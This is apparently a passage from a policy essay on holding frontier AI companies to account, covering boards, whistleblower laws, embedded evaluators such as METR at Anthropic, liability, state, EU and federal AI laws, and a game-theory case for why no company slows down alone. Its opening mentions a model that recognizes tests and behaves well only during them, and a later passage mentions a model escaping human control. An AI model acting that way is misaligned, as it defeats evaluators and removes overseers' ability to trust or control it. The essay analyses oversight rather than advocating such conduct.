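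The test could be a bad one, because the number is arbitrary and a model that recognized the trials might behave well only during them. Amodei's condition has the advantage of covering dangers nobody has thought of. But it applies only if he changes his mind about the belief on which he founded his company, and he doesn't say what evidence would change it. He could keep the broad promise, list two or three findings that would count against his belief, and name someone outside Anthropic who would report them.

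### Reputation, boards and employees

The simplest way to hold a company to a norm is to publish the norm and let people complain. Amodei counts on reputation when he says that rivals copy the practices that attract recruits to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that some candidates praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then misjudge how much recruits care about the practice.

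Concern for its reputation can make a company change course quickly. In October 2026, *Politico* obtained a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to lawmakers. Safety advocates thought it was weak, and one reaction was "viscerally angry". Within four days, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). But this happened only because somebody leaked the draft. Anthropic also presents itself as the careful company, so it had more to lose than a competitor that makes no such claim.

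A board can remove the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Saunders counts this as a failure of OpenAI's governance. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't keep the company together without him. A veto over one training run would be less drastic, so a board might be more willing to use it, but it would need to hear about the run from someone other than the executives who wanted it.

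Anthropic set up a trust to choose a majority of its directors, and the trust's members own none of the company's stock. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public mission. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that mission, and at a listed company they must together hold about $2 million of stock. A farmer who gains little from AI would therefore have trouble suing.

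Employees often know about a problem before any board does. For years, OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose equity worth millions of dollars. Saunders notes that the company could have fired a dissenter on its Safety Advisory Group and then used such an agreement to keep that person from warning the government. OpenAI took steps to undo the agreements after they became public and people inside and outside the company objected.

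Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who report a danger. They can't make anyone notice the danger, and they offer little protection against getting a reputation as a troublemaker in a small industry. Many also cover only reports that a company has broken the law, but a decision to take a terrible risk may be legal.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could check whether a company was following its own rules during training.

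*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six people from the testing group METR moved into Anthropic in October, with the right to publish conclusions that the company can't veto. Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

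Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help attackers or competitors, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. This is better than publishing nothing, but readers still have to trust the evaluator METR, which at least listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A regulator with the right to read the full version could check whether the deletions were justified.

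Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

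Karpf makes a similar point about Amodei's precedent, the supervisors who work inside large banks. They are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who pays the evaluators. He keeps seeing entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000 a year, and expects an evaluator doing comparable work for a fifth of the pay to eventually apply for one. He thinks the arrangement would be less like bank supervision than like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, an energy company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal.

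All frontier companies could instead pay a levy to a public agency, which would choose and assign the evaluators. Companies could then no longer pick a friendly team or dismiss a difficult one. The agency could also bar evaluators for two years from joining any company they had inspected, though that would make it harder to recruit good ones. Companies currently choose their own evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

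### Paying for the damage

Liability makes a company compensate the people it harms, which gives it a financial reason to prevent harm without anyone having to write a detailed rule beforehand. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, so it has a financial reason to spend only up to 1% of what prevention is worth to everyone.

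The threat of liability also does little to restrain a company that thinks it is safe. In 2024 Anthropic argued that a law based on liability should appeal to honest skeptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in at their own peril. Saunders objected that other people would be in peril too. He expects the first AI catastrophe to come from a company that miscalculated the risk or didn't believe in it.

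Amodei now wants both liability and regulation. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. If it did, a weak law could leave the public worse off than no law, because a company that met its requirements would have less to fear from the courts.

### What the law already requires

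California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply mainly to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build very large models. In Europe, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them.

| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
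| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Assess and reduce severe risks, report to regulators on each model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | Yes, they can restrict or withdraw it |

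SB 53 turns a company's framework into something like a legal duty, but the company still writes the framework. It can drop a promise by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would punish a company for secretly ignoring its policy, but it wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from rewriting its promise to pause. The law also protects employees who work on safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. These protections are close to what Saunders wanted, but they exclude most of the staff.

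New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, which banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's changes removed that ban.

Signing the European code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. The code requires each company to set its own level of acceptable risk in advance, and to go ahead only if a model stays within it. Fines under the Act could be far larger than the American ones. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million.

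### Federal bills in December 2026

No federal law of this kind exists yet. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A version called the FRONTIER Act followed in July, with transparency rules, independent audits, incident reports, and stricter duties for larger developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor.

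Three more ambitious bills were on the table by early December. In all of them, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a license before a company could release an advanced model.
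- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before staff or customers use them. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. A company moving as fast as OpenAI did when it released Astra could make many such decisions before the law fully applied.

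Amodei published his own outline on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles, in substance these:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, must test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined procedure.
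3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, for instance by a waiting period before a new model can help build the next.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle goes well beyond the draft that leaked in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), that draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. Officials who thought a model had a 1% chance of escaping human control within three years might have struggled to call that risk imminent, though few people would want to accept it. The draft would also have overridden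 some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can build on.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft translated older proposals and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects that defense. The criticism may have changed the company's position, or Amodei may have been moving that way already. Before the leak, his September essay had called for slowing down.

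Democrats take control of Congress in January, which helps all these proposals. But one professor of public affairs told Stanton he expected the administration to veto whatever passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so sponsors would need many Republican votes. Another professor thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate.

### Why nobody slows down alone

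In theory, a company could slow down tomorrow without a law requiring it. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell of this invented example, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both slow down. If A is sure that B will slow down, A slows down too, because 4 is better than 3. If A expects B to race, A races, because 2 is better than 0. Both can therefore end up racing and getting 2 each, even though they would be better off if both slowed down, and neither can do better by slowing down alone.

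Whether a company should slow down depends on how much it trusts the others to do the same. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p to A on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better only if p is above two-thirds. This threshold is harder to meet with more companies. Suppose there are five, a single racer is enough to spoil the outcome, and each of the others is 90% likely to slow down. If they decide independently, the chance that all four others slow down is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the two-thirds needed. Amodei similarly worries that under self-regulation, one company's defection could put the public at risk even if the rest behaved perfectly.

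Embedded evaluators could help by showing each company that the others had slowed down. A fine of more than 2 points for racing could work even without trust, because slowing down would then be each company's better choice whatever the other did. Penalties are essential if racing is more tempting than in the table. For example, if racing against a slower rival were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would race even when it was certain that the other would slow down.

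In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, who are also helping to create the pressure they feel.

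The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It didn't call for a pause. People who disagree about whether to slow down can still want the option, which probably explains some of the signatures. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

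Companies that coordinate may run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Safety work in general doesn't need an exemption, but a joint promise to delay new products is much closer to what the law forbids.

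The same table could describe the United States and China. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement between them would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared system for testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Inspectors could count missiles, but they would find it much harder to see how quickly a model was improving inside a data center. Amodei would also keep advanced chips from China, which might preserve an American lead but gives China a reason to doubt that an agreement is meant to help both sides.

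### Who should write the law?

Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says about the dangers but shouldn't shape the rules. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make every competitor adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals when they get in its way. He would rather the government use powers it already has, and he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

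The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act take the same view of self-regulation. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Amodei, too, now writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He and Karpf still differ on how much the companies should influence the details. The leaked draft supports Karpf, because the bill a company wrote was weaker than those legislators wrote. But Amodei's newer principles would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which is hard to explain as a commercial advantage.

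People who want less regulation also accuse Anthropic of serving itself, but they fear rules that are too strict. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. This protects the large company from competition. A speed limit for everyone could also help whoever is ahead when it starts, because others would be less able to catch up.

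Lawmakers usually deal with this by exempting smaller firms. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act defended it as covering only the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. But a small firm can build a dangerous model. A start-up with billions in investment and no revenue would fall below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and escape the law's main duties. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that start-up if its model were dangerous and still exempt small companies that build harmless ones, though somebody would have to pay for the testing.
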